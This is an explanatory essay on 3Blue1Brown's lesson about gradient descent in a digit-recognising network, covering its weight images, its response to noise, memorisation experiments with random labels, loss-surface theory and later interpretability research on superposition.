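# 3Blue1Brown's lesson on gradient descent and what its trained digit network learned

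## Looking inside the trained network: weights without edges, and noise read as a 5

In October 2017 Grant Sanderson published a lesson on how neural networks learn, the second in a series on his mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Its example is a network that reads handwritten digits. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which holds a number, its activation. In a fully connected network such as Sanderson's, every neuron takes input from every neuron of the layer before. Adjustable numbers called parameters fix what the network computes: weights set how strongly one neuron influences another, and biases shift each neuron's total up or down.

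Training starts from random parameters and uses example images with known labels. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. It adds up the squared differences for each image and averages the result over all the training images. The gradient gives the slope of the cost with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent uses it to change all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, and repeats this many times.

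Sanderson's network takes in 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28×28 image of a digit. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons each connect these inputs to ten output neurons, one per digit. In the written version of the lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, Sanderson reports that the trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, and about 98% after some changes to the hidden layers. He says the best modern networks reach 99.75%. He also shows some of the misclassified digits, which are drawn badly enough that a human reader might hesitate too.

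The 96% is in line with results from similar programs. Michael Nielsen, whose online textbook contains the code Sanderson adapted, reached 95.42% with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons and 96.59% with 100, each the best of three runs. Nielsen warns that results will vary because every run starts from different random weights.

### The weight images

A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the 784 products and a bias, and uses the sigmoid function to squash the total into a number between 0 and 1. Each weight belongs to one pixel, so plotting the weights at their pixels' positions, with one colour for positive and another for negative, gives a 28×28 picture of what raises and lowers that neuron's activation. The sixteen pictures, one for each neuron in the layer, show 12,544 of the network's 13,002 parameters.

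In the first video of the series, Sanderson hoped that the first hidden layer might detect short edges and the next might assemble them into loops and lines. An edge detector would be easy to spot in a weight image as a short band of positive weights with negative weights alongside and weights near zero elsewhere. A pen stroke along the band would raise the weighted sum. If the whole area were uniformly bright, the positive and negative contributions would cancel.

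None of the sixteen pictures looks like that. Sanderson calls them "almost random", and in the video, transcribed in Curatube's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, he adds that there are some very loose patterns in the middle. He says that in the space of 13,002 parameters the network "found itself a happy little local minimum" that classifies most images without the expected patterns. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters from which every small change raises the cost, though a lower cost may exist elsewhere. The pictures settle only whether the network looks for edges. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has 16 weights, none of which belongs to a pixel, and the lesson does not cover whether any of these neurons responds to loops.

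In the video the network misses the patterns "we might have hoped for", but in the written version it misses "more generalizable patterns", a stronger claim that the accuracy figure does not support. The network gets 96% of new digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it has learned something that carries over to images outside its training set, whatever its weights look like. The claim is more defensible if it means carrying over to images unlike those in MNIST, the public collection of digits that Sanderson used. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a larger fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on MNIST test images damaged in various ways. Its accuracy was 86.7% on digits with motion blur, 50.6% on brightened digits and 34.1% on digits with a stripe across them.

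### A confident answer to noise

Sanderson then feeds in an image of random pixel values. The neuron for 5 lights up as strongly as it does for a real 5, though one might hope that all ten output neurons would stay faint or light up about equally. Sanderson concludes that even if the network can recognise digits, "it has no idea how to draw them".

Sanderson attributes much of this to the training setup. Every training image showed a clear digit of standard size in the middle of the grid. *The MNIST Database* reports that each digit was shifted so that its centre of mass fell on the centre of the image. Sanderson also says that the cost function never gave the network "an incentive to be anything but utterly confident".

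However, the cost is a squared error, which favours an uncertain answer when the training data are ambiguous. Suppose 70% of the people who draw a certain squiggle mean a 4 and 30% mean a 9. If the output neuron for 4 has activation *a*, the expected cost from that neuron is 0.7(1 − *a*)² + 0.3*a*², which is lowest at *a* = 0.7. But the cost is averaged only over the training images, and none of them are noise, so the network's answer to noise doesn't affect it. The network's confidence about noise therefore comes more from the choice of training images than from the cost formula.

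### Shuffled pixels

Sanderson also points out that nothing in the training algorithm uses the fact that some pixels are next to others. We can show with a short argument that this is literally true.

If we apply one fixed shuffle of the 784 pixel positions to every image, the digits all turn into the same kind of unreadable speckle. If we also move the weights of each neuron in the first hidden layer in the same way, every weight follows its pixel. Each neuron's input, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄ plus a bias, is then the same sum with its terms in a different order, so every activation in the network stays the same, including the answer.

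The same argument applies to training. Gradient descent corrects each weight based on the brightness of its pixel and an error term that the shuffle doesn't change. If two networks start with matching weights and one trains on normal digits while the other trains on shuffled ones, their weights will still match after every step. Random starting weights are also equally likely to fall in any arrangement, so a fully connected network should, on average, do exactly as well on shuffled digits as on normal ones.

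This explains why the network has no built-in preference for edges, but it doesn't show that the network can't learn them. Neighbouring pixels in real digits tend to be bright together, since a pen stroke is several pixels wide, and training can pick up that pattern. There is a hint of this in Sanderson's pictures of the weights, which he describes later in the written lesson as "strange blobby shapes". A blob is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar weights, which independent random numbers would hardly ever produce.

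### Pixels that are always dark

The lesson leaves out a further cause. The explanation below is derived from the published code, not measured on the network in the video.

For a single training image, the gradient for a weight is the activation of its input times the error term of the neuron it feeds. 3b1b's *network.py*, the program in Sanderson's public repository, computes this product. If a pixel is dark in every training image, its activation is always zero, so the gradient for each of its weights is too, and gradient descent never changes them. The program also has no weight decay, a common addition that gradually pulls all weights towards zero during training. The dark pixels' weights therefore keep their initial values, which the program, like Nielsen's original, draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

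MNIST has many pixels that are always dark, mostly near the border. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), a statistics paper that uses the digits as a test case, counts 65 pixels that are zero in all 70,000 images. Nielsen trains on only 50,000 of these images, and Sanderson's program loads its data through a function with the same name as Nielsen's. Any subset of the images has at least 65 always-dark pixels, and may have more. Needham (2013), in *Kaggle Digit Recognizer*, found 76 pixels that never vary in the training file of an online contest built on the same digits.

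Suppose a noise image gives each of these pixels a random brightness, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared brightness is then 1/3, and the 65 products of brightness and weight add up to a random shift in a neuron's input, with standard deviation √(65/3), or about 4.7. With 76 pixels it would be 5.0. The sigmoid turns an input of +4.7 into 0.99 and −4.7 into 0.01, so the normally dark pixels alone can push a neuron nearly all the way on or off through weights that training never changed.

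Most of that shift is also the same from one noise image to the next. The average pixel brightness of 0.5 contributes a fixed part, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across neurons, and the variation between images adds only about 2.3. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the image. A given network should therefore favour the same digit for many different noise images, and a network trained from another random start should favour a different digit. Sanderson shows only one noise image and one answer, so the video can't confirm this, but it would be quick to test.

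The dark pixels are probably not the main source of the effect, because noise also lights the other 719 pixels. If the weights on those 719 had kept their initial spread, all 784 pixels together would shift a neuron's input by about ±16. Training changes those weights by amounts that can't be determined from the code alone. A saturated hidden layer only passes a pattern of near-zeros and near-ones to the next layer. The network can then produce a confident 5 because training has shaped the later layers to turn such patterns into definite answers.

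The size of the starting weights matters a great deal here. A later chapter of Nielsen's book, reprinted as LibreTexts' *Weight initialization*, calls the standard deviation of 1 "quite ad hoc" and promises a better choice. The usual remedy is to divide the starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs, which for this network is √784 = 28. The 65 dark pixels would then shift a neuron's input by only about 0.17.

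Izmailov and colleagues described the same mechanism, which they call the problem of dead pixels, in a study of Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many weight settings that all fit the data, instead of using just one. If the data don't constrain a weight, its values are random draws, much like the weights that training left unchanged in Sanderson's network. The researchers compared the Bayesian network with an ordinary one trained with a penalty on large weights, which drives the unconstrained weights to zero. On digits with added Gaussian noise, the ordinary network got 70.6% right and the Bayesian one 43.2%.

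A more specific test added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. This greatly reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy and barely affected the ordinary network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation reduced both networks' accuracy about equally. Izmailov and colleagues also note that without the penalty the weights of dead pixels "will remain at their initial values", and they varied the size of those values in ordinary networks trained without it. Smaller initial weights gave better accuracy on most kinds of damage. The largest standard deviation they used for the initial weights was about 0.58, well below Sanderson's. These tests measure accuracy on damaged digits, not confidence on pure noise, so they support the mechanism but don't reproduce Sanderson's demonstration.

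The dark pixels also affect the weight images. Each of the 65 pixels connects to 16 neurons, so at least 1,040 weights, about 8% of all the parameters, still have their random starting values. Weights from pixels that are lit in only a few images will have changed little. The weight images should therefore look random around the border, with loose patterns in the middle, however good those patterns are.

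It also complicates the remark about a local minimum. Changing any of those 1,040 weights does not change the cost, so the network cannot be at a point where every small step raises the cost. At best, it is at a minimum that is flat in at least 1,040 dimensions. Setting all of those weights to zero would clean up the edges of the pictures without changing the cost.

### Networks in which strokes do appear

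Sixteen pictures from one training run, judged by eye, are weak evidence that a network has learned no structure. A viewer can also read too much into such pictures. In *Looking for the Number 4 Inside the Black Box*, the hobbyist blogger Determined Quokka trained a somewhat larger digit network and found a few first-layer neurons with localised weights among many noisy ones. One looked so much like a 4 that the blogger took it for part of a 4 detector, but tracing the connections back from the output neuron for 4 showed that other neurons mattered more. This brief, informal experiment proves little about networks in general, but it illustrates why a picture of weights needs a second check. Sanderson's interactive demo allows one such check, because users can draw a 3, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which hidden neurons change as the network's answer changes.

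Better evidence comes from changing how the network trains. Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network with a penalty on large weights and drew its first-layer weights the way Sanderson did. They describe the picture as "highly structured", with weights near zero around the border. The same picture for their Bayesian network looks like noise, although that network classifies ordinary MNIST digits about as well.

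Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, went further by choosing a network whose weights are easier to analyse. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them, with no sigmoid or similar function. The score for each digit then depends only on products of pairs of inputs, and standard linear algebra can rewrite it as

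score = λ₁(**v**₁·**x**)² + λ₂(**v**₂·**x**)² + …

Here **x** is the input, each **v** is a pattern called an eigenvector, and each λ is a number that gives the pattern's importance and sign. The formula is equivalent to the layer's original computation. Each pattern can be projected back onto the pixels and drawn as an image.

Many of these images are readable. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative patterns tend to mark features that would make the image a different digit, such as an upward curve where the 5 should have its top stroke. Only a small fraction of the 512 patterns per digit matter, and keeping just a handful lowers accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading patterns were also stable across separate training runs, with a cosine similarity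 of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

How readable the patterns are depends heavily on noise in the training images. Without regularisation, the patterns concentrate on certain outlying pixels. When Pearce and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs, the patterns looked more like digits, and more noise strengthened the effect. Most other treatments had much less effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made little difference even at high rates. Weight decay reduced the number of patterns that mattered but hardly changed what they looked like. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images smoothed the patterns, but they still concentrated on outlying pixels.

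The effect of noise between the layers is less settled. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear digit networks, reports that such noise made the patterns easier to interpret. Pearce and colleagues found that adding noise to the activations had no measurable effect, and suggest their networks may be too shallow for it to matter.

The result for weight decay seems to conflict with the clean borders that Izmailov and colleagues got by penalising large weights, probably because the two groups were looking at different pixels. A penalty removes weights that don't help with the training images, such as those of pixels that are always dark. The weight of a pixel that is lit in a few dozen training images can remain, because it helps with those images. Input noise reduces such a weight more strongly, because the pixel now flickers in every image and a large weight there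 disturbs the neuron each time.

These results show that the shuffled-pixel argument cannot fully explain why Sanderson's network has no visible edges. The bilinear network is fully connected, so its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and neither does independent Gaussian noise on each pixel. Strokes appeared anyway, so they must have come from regularities in the digits.

The comparison is limited because the patterns in the bilinear network combine many neurons' contributions, whereas Sanderson looked at neurons one at a time. A layer may contain clear strokes that no single neuron displays. His network is also far smaller and uses a different activation function. Readable patterns also do not guarantee sensible behaviour on strange inputs. Pearce and colleagues used the patterns to design masks that, when added to an image, push the network towards a chosen wrong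 digit. The masks worked considerably better than random ones, even on a network trained with noise. On a network trained without noise, they could build a working mask entirely from pixels at the outer edge of the image, each lit in fewer than 1% of the digits.

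## Experiments with random labels: when networks memorise and when they find patterns

The video closes with a short interview with Lisha Li, who did a PhD in deep learning, about research on how image networks learn. She and Sanderson don't name the three papers they have in mind, but the video's description links to them. Sanderson's weight pictures show what one network ended up with, while the researchers discussed in the clip changed the training data, most drastically by making the labels random, to see how this affected training. In the transcript on Curatube, Sanderson asks whether lowering the cost reflects "any sort of structure in the image" or "just memorization".

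### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In the first paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained again with the same settings. The table gives their results without weight decay or random cropping of the images, where guessing would score 10%. The convolutional networks in it apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image.

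| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

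Sanderson says in the clip that the network reached the same training accuracy with random labels as with proper ones. This is true for CIFAR-10 but slightly overstated for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and 99.53% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning would probably close the gap.

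The researchers also altered the images, first applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all of them, then a different shuffle to each, and then replacing the photographs with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They started converging even sooner on noise than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because the noise images lie further apart and are easier to separate. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every label, true or false, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. The networks were evidently using the remaining true labels while memorising the false ones.

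These results rule out a popular explanation of generalisation, a network's success on inputs outside its training data. On that account, a network has limited capacity, so if it fits the training data it must have found a real pattern. One formal measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. Label *n* training examples +1 or −1 by coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ, find the function *h* in the network's repertoire that agrees with them best, and average over many sets of flips:

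R = average over σ of max*ₕ* (1/*n*)(σ₁*h*(*x*₁) + … + σₙ*h*(*x*ₙ))

If *h* answers +1 or −1, an R near 0 means the repertoire can't fit coin flips, and an R of 1 means it can fit any labelling. The classical guarantees put a limit on the gap between training and test accuracy, and that limit grows with R. For networks like those in the table, R is close to 1, so the limit is too high to rule out even the largest possible gap.

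The difficulty isn't specific to this formula. The small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its architecture, size and training algorithm were the same both times, so no quantity that depends only on those three can account for the difference. Regularisation doesn't account for it either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and Inception could still fit random labels with weight decay switched on. (AlexNet could not.)

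The experiment shows that networks can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, but not that they memorise real data too. A perfect fit on the training set can come with no generalisation, as with random labels, or with good generalisation, as Zhang and colleagues show using MNIST. A kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to all the training images, can fit every MNIST training label exactly by solving one large system of linear equations, and it still gets only 1.2% of the test digits wrong.

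### Easy digits, hard digits and noise

Li describes the second paper, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), as "not exactly rebuttal paper", which is fair. In it, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues accepted that networks can memorise noise and looked for signs that they treat real data differently.

In one experiment, researchers trained a fully connected network for a single epoch (one pass through the training data) from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If the network simply stored examples one by one, we would not expect some to be consistently easier than others, so the easy ones presumably fit patterns that the network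 picks up early. Results for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network still makes some use of patterns shared across images.

Arpit and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, the same as Sanderson's, on 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels. They measured how strongly the cost during training depended on each training example. A minority of examples had a large influence when the digits were real, but nearly all did when the data were random, as one would expect if the network has to learn each random example separately.

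They also mixed true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had, but tracked accuracy on held-out images throughout training. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the false labels. This is the best evidence in the paper that networks learn patterns first and memorise later. To check that the network's later solution was more complicated, they counted how many images changed class after an imperceptible change to their pixels. The count rose sharply as the network fitted the false labels.

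The two groups differ somewhat on regularisation. Zhang and colleagues played down its importance because networks generalise without it. Arpit and colleagues found that it can slow memorisation a good deal while hardly affecting accuracy on real images, and that dropout did this best. Both can be right, since regularisation can hinder memorisation without being the reason networks generalise.

Li's description of the training curves is harder to confirm. She says that with random data the curve "went down very slowly, almost in a linear fashion", whereas with proper labels it dropped fast after some initial fiddling. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a delay with random labels, but say that "once the fitting starts, it converges quickly". Overall, they say, random labels slow training by a small constant factor. Arpit and colleagues agree that noise takes longer to fit, and that the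 extra time grows with the size of the dataset, but they don't report a linear decline.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) fitted a formula to the training times of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The formula gives about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on the full training set with true labels, and about 36 with random ones. Li is right that random labels are harder to fit, but a factor of three is modest. The shape of the curve probably depends on the network and its settings.

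### Local minima of similar quality

In the third paper, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to explain why large networks trained from different random starts perform about equally well, even though the cost function has many local minima.

They wrote a network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value times the product of the weights along it, provided that every neuron on the path is active. They then made several simplifying assumptions:

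- Every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network many paths start from the same pixel.
- Whether a path is active is a matter of chance and has nothing to do with the input.
- Most of the weights are redundant, and the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

With these assumptions, the cost function has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. The mathematics of spin glasses was already known. In a large network of this kind, nearly all local minima have costs in a narrow band just above the lowest possible cost. The number of local minima outside this band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

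Li's summary, that the minima are "of equal quality", matches this. Her further claim, that structured data should therefore make a good minimum easier to find, doesn't follow. The inputs in the model are random, and the labels drop out of the derivation or disappear into a constant. The predicted landscape is the same for true and random labels, so it can't explain why one is easier to fit than the other.

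The result also offers little reassurance about a network as small as Sanderson's, which has 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Choromanska and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on MNIST digits reduced to 10×10 pixels. The large networks ended up with similar costs, but the small ones often got stuck in poor minima. Judging by its test accuracy, Sanderson's network found a good minimum, but another run might not do as well.

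Later researchers kept the general picture but dropped much of the derivation. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) singles out the first two assumptions above as unrealistic and drops most of the full set of assumptions. In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) showed that bad minima do exist, at least in tiny networks. They constructed ten data points on which a sigmoid network with two hidden neurons has a local minimum with 40% accuracy, although other weights give 80%.

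Real networks also differ from spin glasses in their curvature. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) points out that they have a few directions of very strong curvature and many that are almost flat. Sanderson's network has flat directions too, because of its dark pixels. Still, the survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the predicted pattern appears in many practical applications. Where the cost is high and the gradient is zero, there is usually a direction that leads downhill, and local minima tend to have a cost close to the lowest possible.

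### Could Sanderson's network memorise its digits?

The networks in the table above have at least 24 parameters for every training image. Sanderson's network has 13,002 parameters for the 60,000 training digits in MNIST, or about one for every five images, which makes memorisation much less plausible.

A random label chosen from ten options holds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so random labels for 60,000 digits hold about 199,000 bits. To store them all, the network would need 15.3 bits per parameter. If it trained on only 50,000 digits, as Nielsen's original program does, it would need 12.8. The weights from pixels that are always dark can't store anything about the training images, so the other parameters would each need to store slightly more.

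Several groups have measured how much trained networks can store by giving them random data until they can hold no more:

- Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found about 5 bits per parameter, with a range of 3 to 6, in networks that process sequences. They tuned the settings over hundreds to thousands of training runs.
- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits in GPT-style language models. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.
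- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on random labels.

We can translate these figures into digits. If a network gets a fraction *p* of random ten-way labels right, it must have stored at least

log₂ 10 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂ 9

bits per label. Setting this equal to the available storage gives the highest training accuracy that Sanderson's network could reach on 60,000 randomly labelled digits, if the capacity figure applied to it.

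| Capacity per parameter | Digits whose random labels would fit | Best training accuracy on all 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | about 19,600 | about 60% |
| 3.6 bits | about 14,100 | about 51% |
| 0.78 bits | about 3,100 | about 27% |

None of these measurements used a small sigmoid network, and they differ by a factor of six, so the table is only a rough guide. But even the highest estimate is a third of what the network would need. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured the largest training set that ordinary image classifiers could fit perfectly. With random labels, that size was well below the number of parameters, which for Sanderson's network would mean fewer than 13,002 digits. The paper also found that networks with sigmoid-like activation functions fit less data than networks with ReLU, the more modern function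 that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. The proof uses *d* weights to project the examples onto a line, so that each lands at a different point. It then places *n* thresholds between neighbouring points and chooses *n* output weights one after another, each correcting the value at the next point along. For MNIST this comes to 120,784 weights, nine times what Sanderson's network has, so the theorem doesn't settle whether his network could memorise random labels.

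That many parameters are enough, but they aren't necessary. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) gives a construction in which the number of parameters grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of examples. But in a similar construction in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), the number of bits needed for each parameter also grows roughly as the square root, so the total storage is still about proportional to the number of examples. At 32 bits each, Sanderson's parameters would take up 416,000 bits, twice what the random labels require. Simple counting therefore can't rule out memorisation, and the case against it rests on what training has achieved in practice.

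The capacity estimates mean that the network's success on the training digits, like its accuracy on new ones, is evidence that it found a pattern. Training success would not be evidence of this for Zhang's much larger networks. Running Sanderson's program on random labels would check the estimates directly. If they are roughly right, training accuracy should stall at 60% or well below.

A lack of room to memorise does not fully explain why networks find patterns, though. The small network that Arpit and colleagues trained on shrunken digits has about 3,600 parameters, and random labels for its 1,000 examples hold about 3,300 bits. That is less than one bit per parameter, well within the two higher capacity estimates, yet the network still trained differently on real digits than on noise. Across many networks, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the more a network's capacity for correct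 labels exceeded its capacity for random ones, the smaller the gap between its training and test accuracy tended to be.

### What memorising networks do with new images

Attri and Guth studied how memorising networks classify images they were not trained on. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, 20 with one shared set of random labels, and 20 on random pixels. The networks trained on true labels mostly agreed with one another on new images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more while each grew more confident. Across random starts, the labels they gave a new image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

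This rules out the idea that a network that has memorised its training data gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If all the networks judged similarity in the same way, they would give the same answers. The result is also relevant to Sanderson's network, which confidently classified an image of noise as a 5. A network can be very confident about an answer that depends only on its starting weights, so agreement between separately trained networks is a better sign of a real pattern than the confidence of any one of them.

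Their second finding is more puzzling at first sight. With more training images, the networks needed to see each image fewer times, even when the labels were random and one image could reveal nothing about another's label. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on *n* images closely followed

*t* = *a* + *b*/*n*

where *a* was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of *b* was nearly the same in all three cases, at 72,000 to 78,000. For random labels, this means about 59 epochs with 3,125 images but only 36 with 50,000.

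Attri and Guth take this as a sign that the network doesn't learn arbitrary examples independently, but they don't identify the mechanism. The reason may simply be that training includes a fixed start-up phase. Multiplying the formula by *n* gives the total number of image presentations, *an* + *b*. This is a fixed number per image plus a start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, which is some 600 training steps if the batches contain 128 images. A larger dataset spreads those 75,000 presentations over more images. If this is the full explanation, learning one example need not help much with learning the others.

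Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST after redrawing 80% of the labels at random, which changed about 72% of all labels. The network classified only 34% of test digits correctly, but a simple geometric classifier applied to the activations of its later layers got over 80% right. They built this classifier from the same corrupted labels, so it had no extra information.

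This result is less surprising given that, even with the corrupted labels, about 28% of the images labelled 5 really are 5s, while each of the other nine digits makes up only about 8%. A method that looks at the whole group can pick out the most common digit, whereas the network's output has been trained to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. Notably, the inner layers still keep the digits far enough apart for this to work.

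Ketha and Ramaswamy also report 95% for a network trained on completely random labels, but here they built the classifier with the true labels. This shows that the layer preserved the differences between digits, but not that training on random labels taught it anything about them.

Memorising random labels may not even preserve the useful information that a network's features held before training. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They then used its internal features to classify test images by comparing them with correctly labelled training images. Accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 40.6% before any training, so memorisation had destroyed most of the useful information. The loss may be smaller on MNIST because its digits are much easier to tell apart to begin with.

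Anagnostidis and colleagues then added data augmentation, showing the network randomly cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of each image. The network still memorised the random labels, but its features now gave 76.2%. Their explanation is that the network lacked the capacity to memorise so many versions of each image separately, so it had to learn what the versions had in common. Sanderson's network had no augmentation, but it had so few parameters per digit that it was probably under similar pressure to learn common patterns.

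## Neuron-by-neuron studies of larger networks: do readable parts appear?

Sanderson's network classified 96% of new digits correctly, but that accuracy did not show how it did so, and he found no edge detectors when he looked for them. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with networks hundreds to millions of times larger. They did find the parts Sanderson hoped for in the early layers of image networks. Deeper neurons seemed so hard to interpret that much of the field stopped studying neurons one at a time, until several groups resumed in 2026.

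### Edges, curves, cats and cars

In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Some of its early neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. A few layers later, others respond to curves of a particular orientation. Each of these curve detectors has positive weights from neurons that detect lines along the curve and negative weights from neurons that detect lines crossing it.

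The architecture makes such parts more likely. A neuron in InceptionV1's first layer sees a window of only 7×7 pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position. The window is too small for a whole object, so the neuron has to detect something small and local. In the digit network, each neuron in the first hidden layer has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so it isn't restricted to local features.

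Deeper in InceptionV1, the researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which are called polysemantic neurons. The best known responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay also traced a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this as a sign that the network was storing more concepts than it had neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

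### Five concepts in two neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts. In a symmetrical version, the two activations are coordinates, and the concepts are points spaced 72° apart on the unit circle. The first concept is at (1, 0), the second is at (0.31, 0.95), and so on.

A later neuron can detect one of the five concepts by using that concept's coordinates as its weights. Its weighted sum is 1 if that concept is present, 0.31 if a neighbouring concept is present instead, and −0.81 if either of the other two is. With a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU, it outputs 0.69 for its own concept and 0 for the rest, so the two earlier neurons can represent all five concepts without errors.

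This works only while one concept is present at a time. If the first and third appear together, their activations add up to a shorter arrow, of length 0.62, that points exactly at the second. The later neurons then detect the second concept, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. Superposition therefore helps only if most concepts are rare enough that they seldom appear together. Larger layers have room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Astral Codex Ten also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to handle 400 features with 30 neurons.

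Anyone who looked at one of the two neurons alone would see it respond to several unrelated concepts. It is less safe to infer superposition from a polysemantic neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. For example, two neurons might represent only two concepts, as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

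Sanderson returns to this subject in a 2024 lesson from the same series, on how language models might store facts. He builds a neuron that holds the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In his toy model, "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "basketball" are perpendicular directions in the list of numbers that the model keeps for a piece of text. The neuron's weights are the sum of the first two directions and its bias is −1, so the full name gives 2 − 1 = 1 and either name alone gives 0. When active, the neuron adds the basketball direction to the list. Sanderson warns that real neurons rarely represent one clean thing like this, and offers superposition as a possible reason.

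If superposition is the reason, studying neurons one by one won't work, and researchers first have to separate the concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in a layer's activations, converts them into a much longer list of numbers called features, and reconstructs the activations from that list. It is trained to keep reconstruction errors small and most features at zero. In the example above, it would convert two activations into five features, with only one active at a time.

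### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. A smaller network has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

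That last observation is his main evidence against superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata found coarser concepts instead. He also says that nothing later in the network uses the car signal from the dog neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example of such a circuit. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now explains the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape they share.

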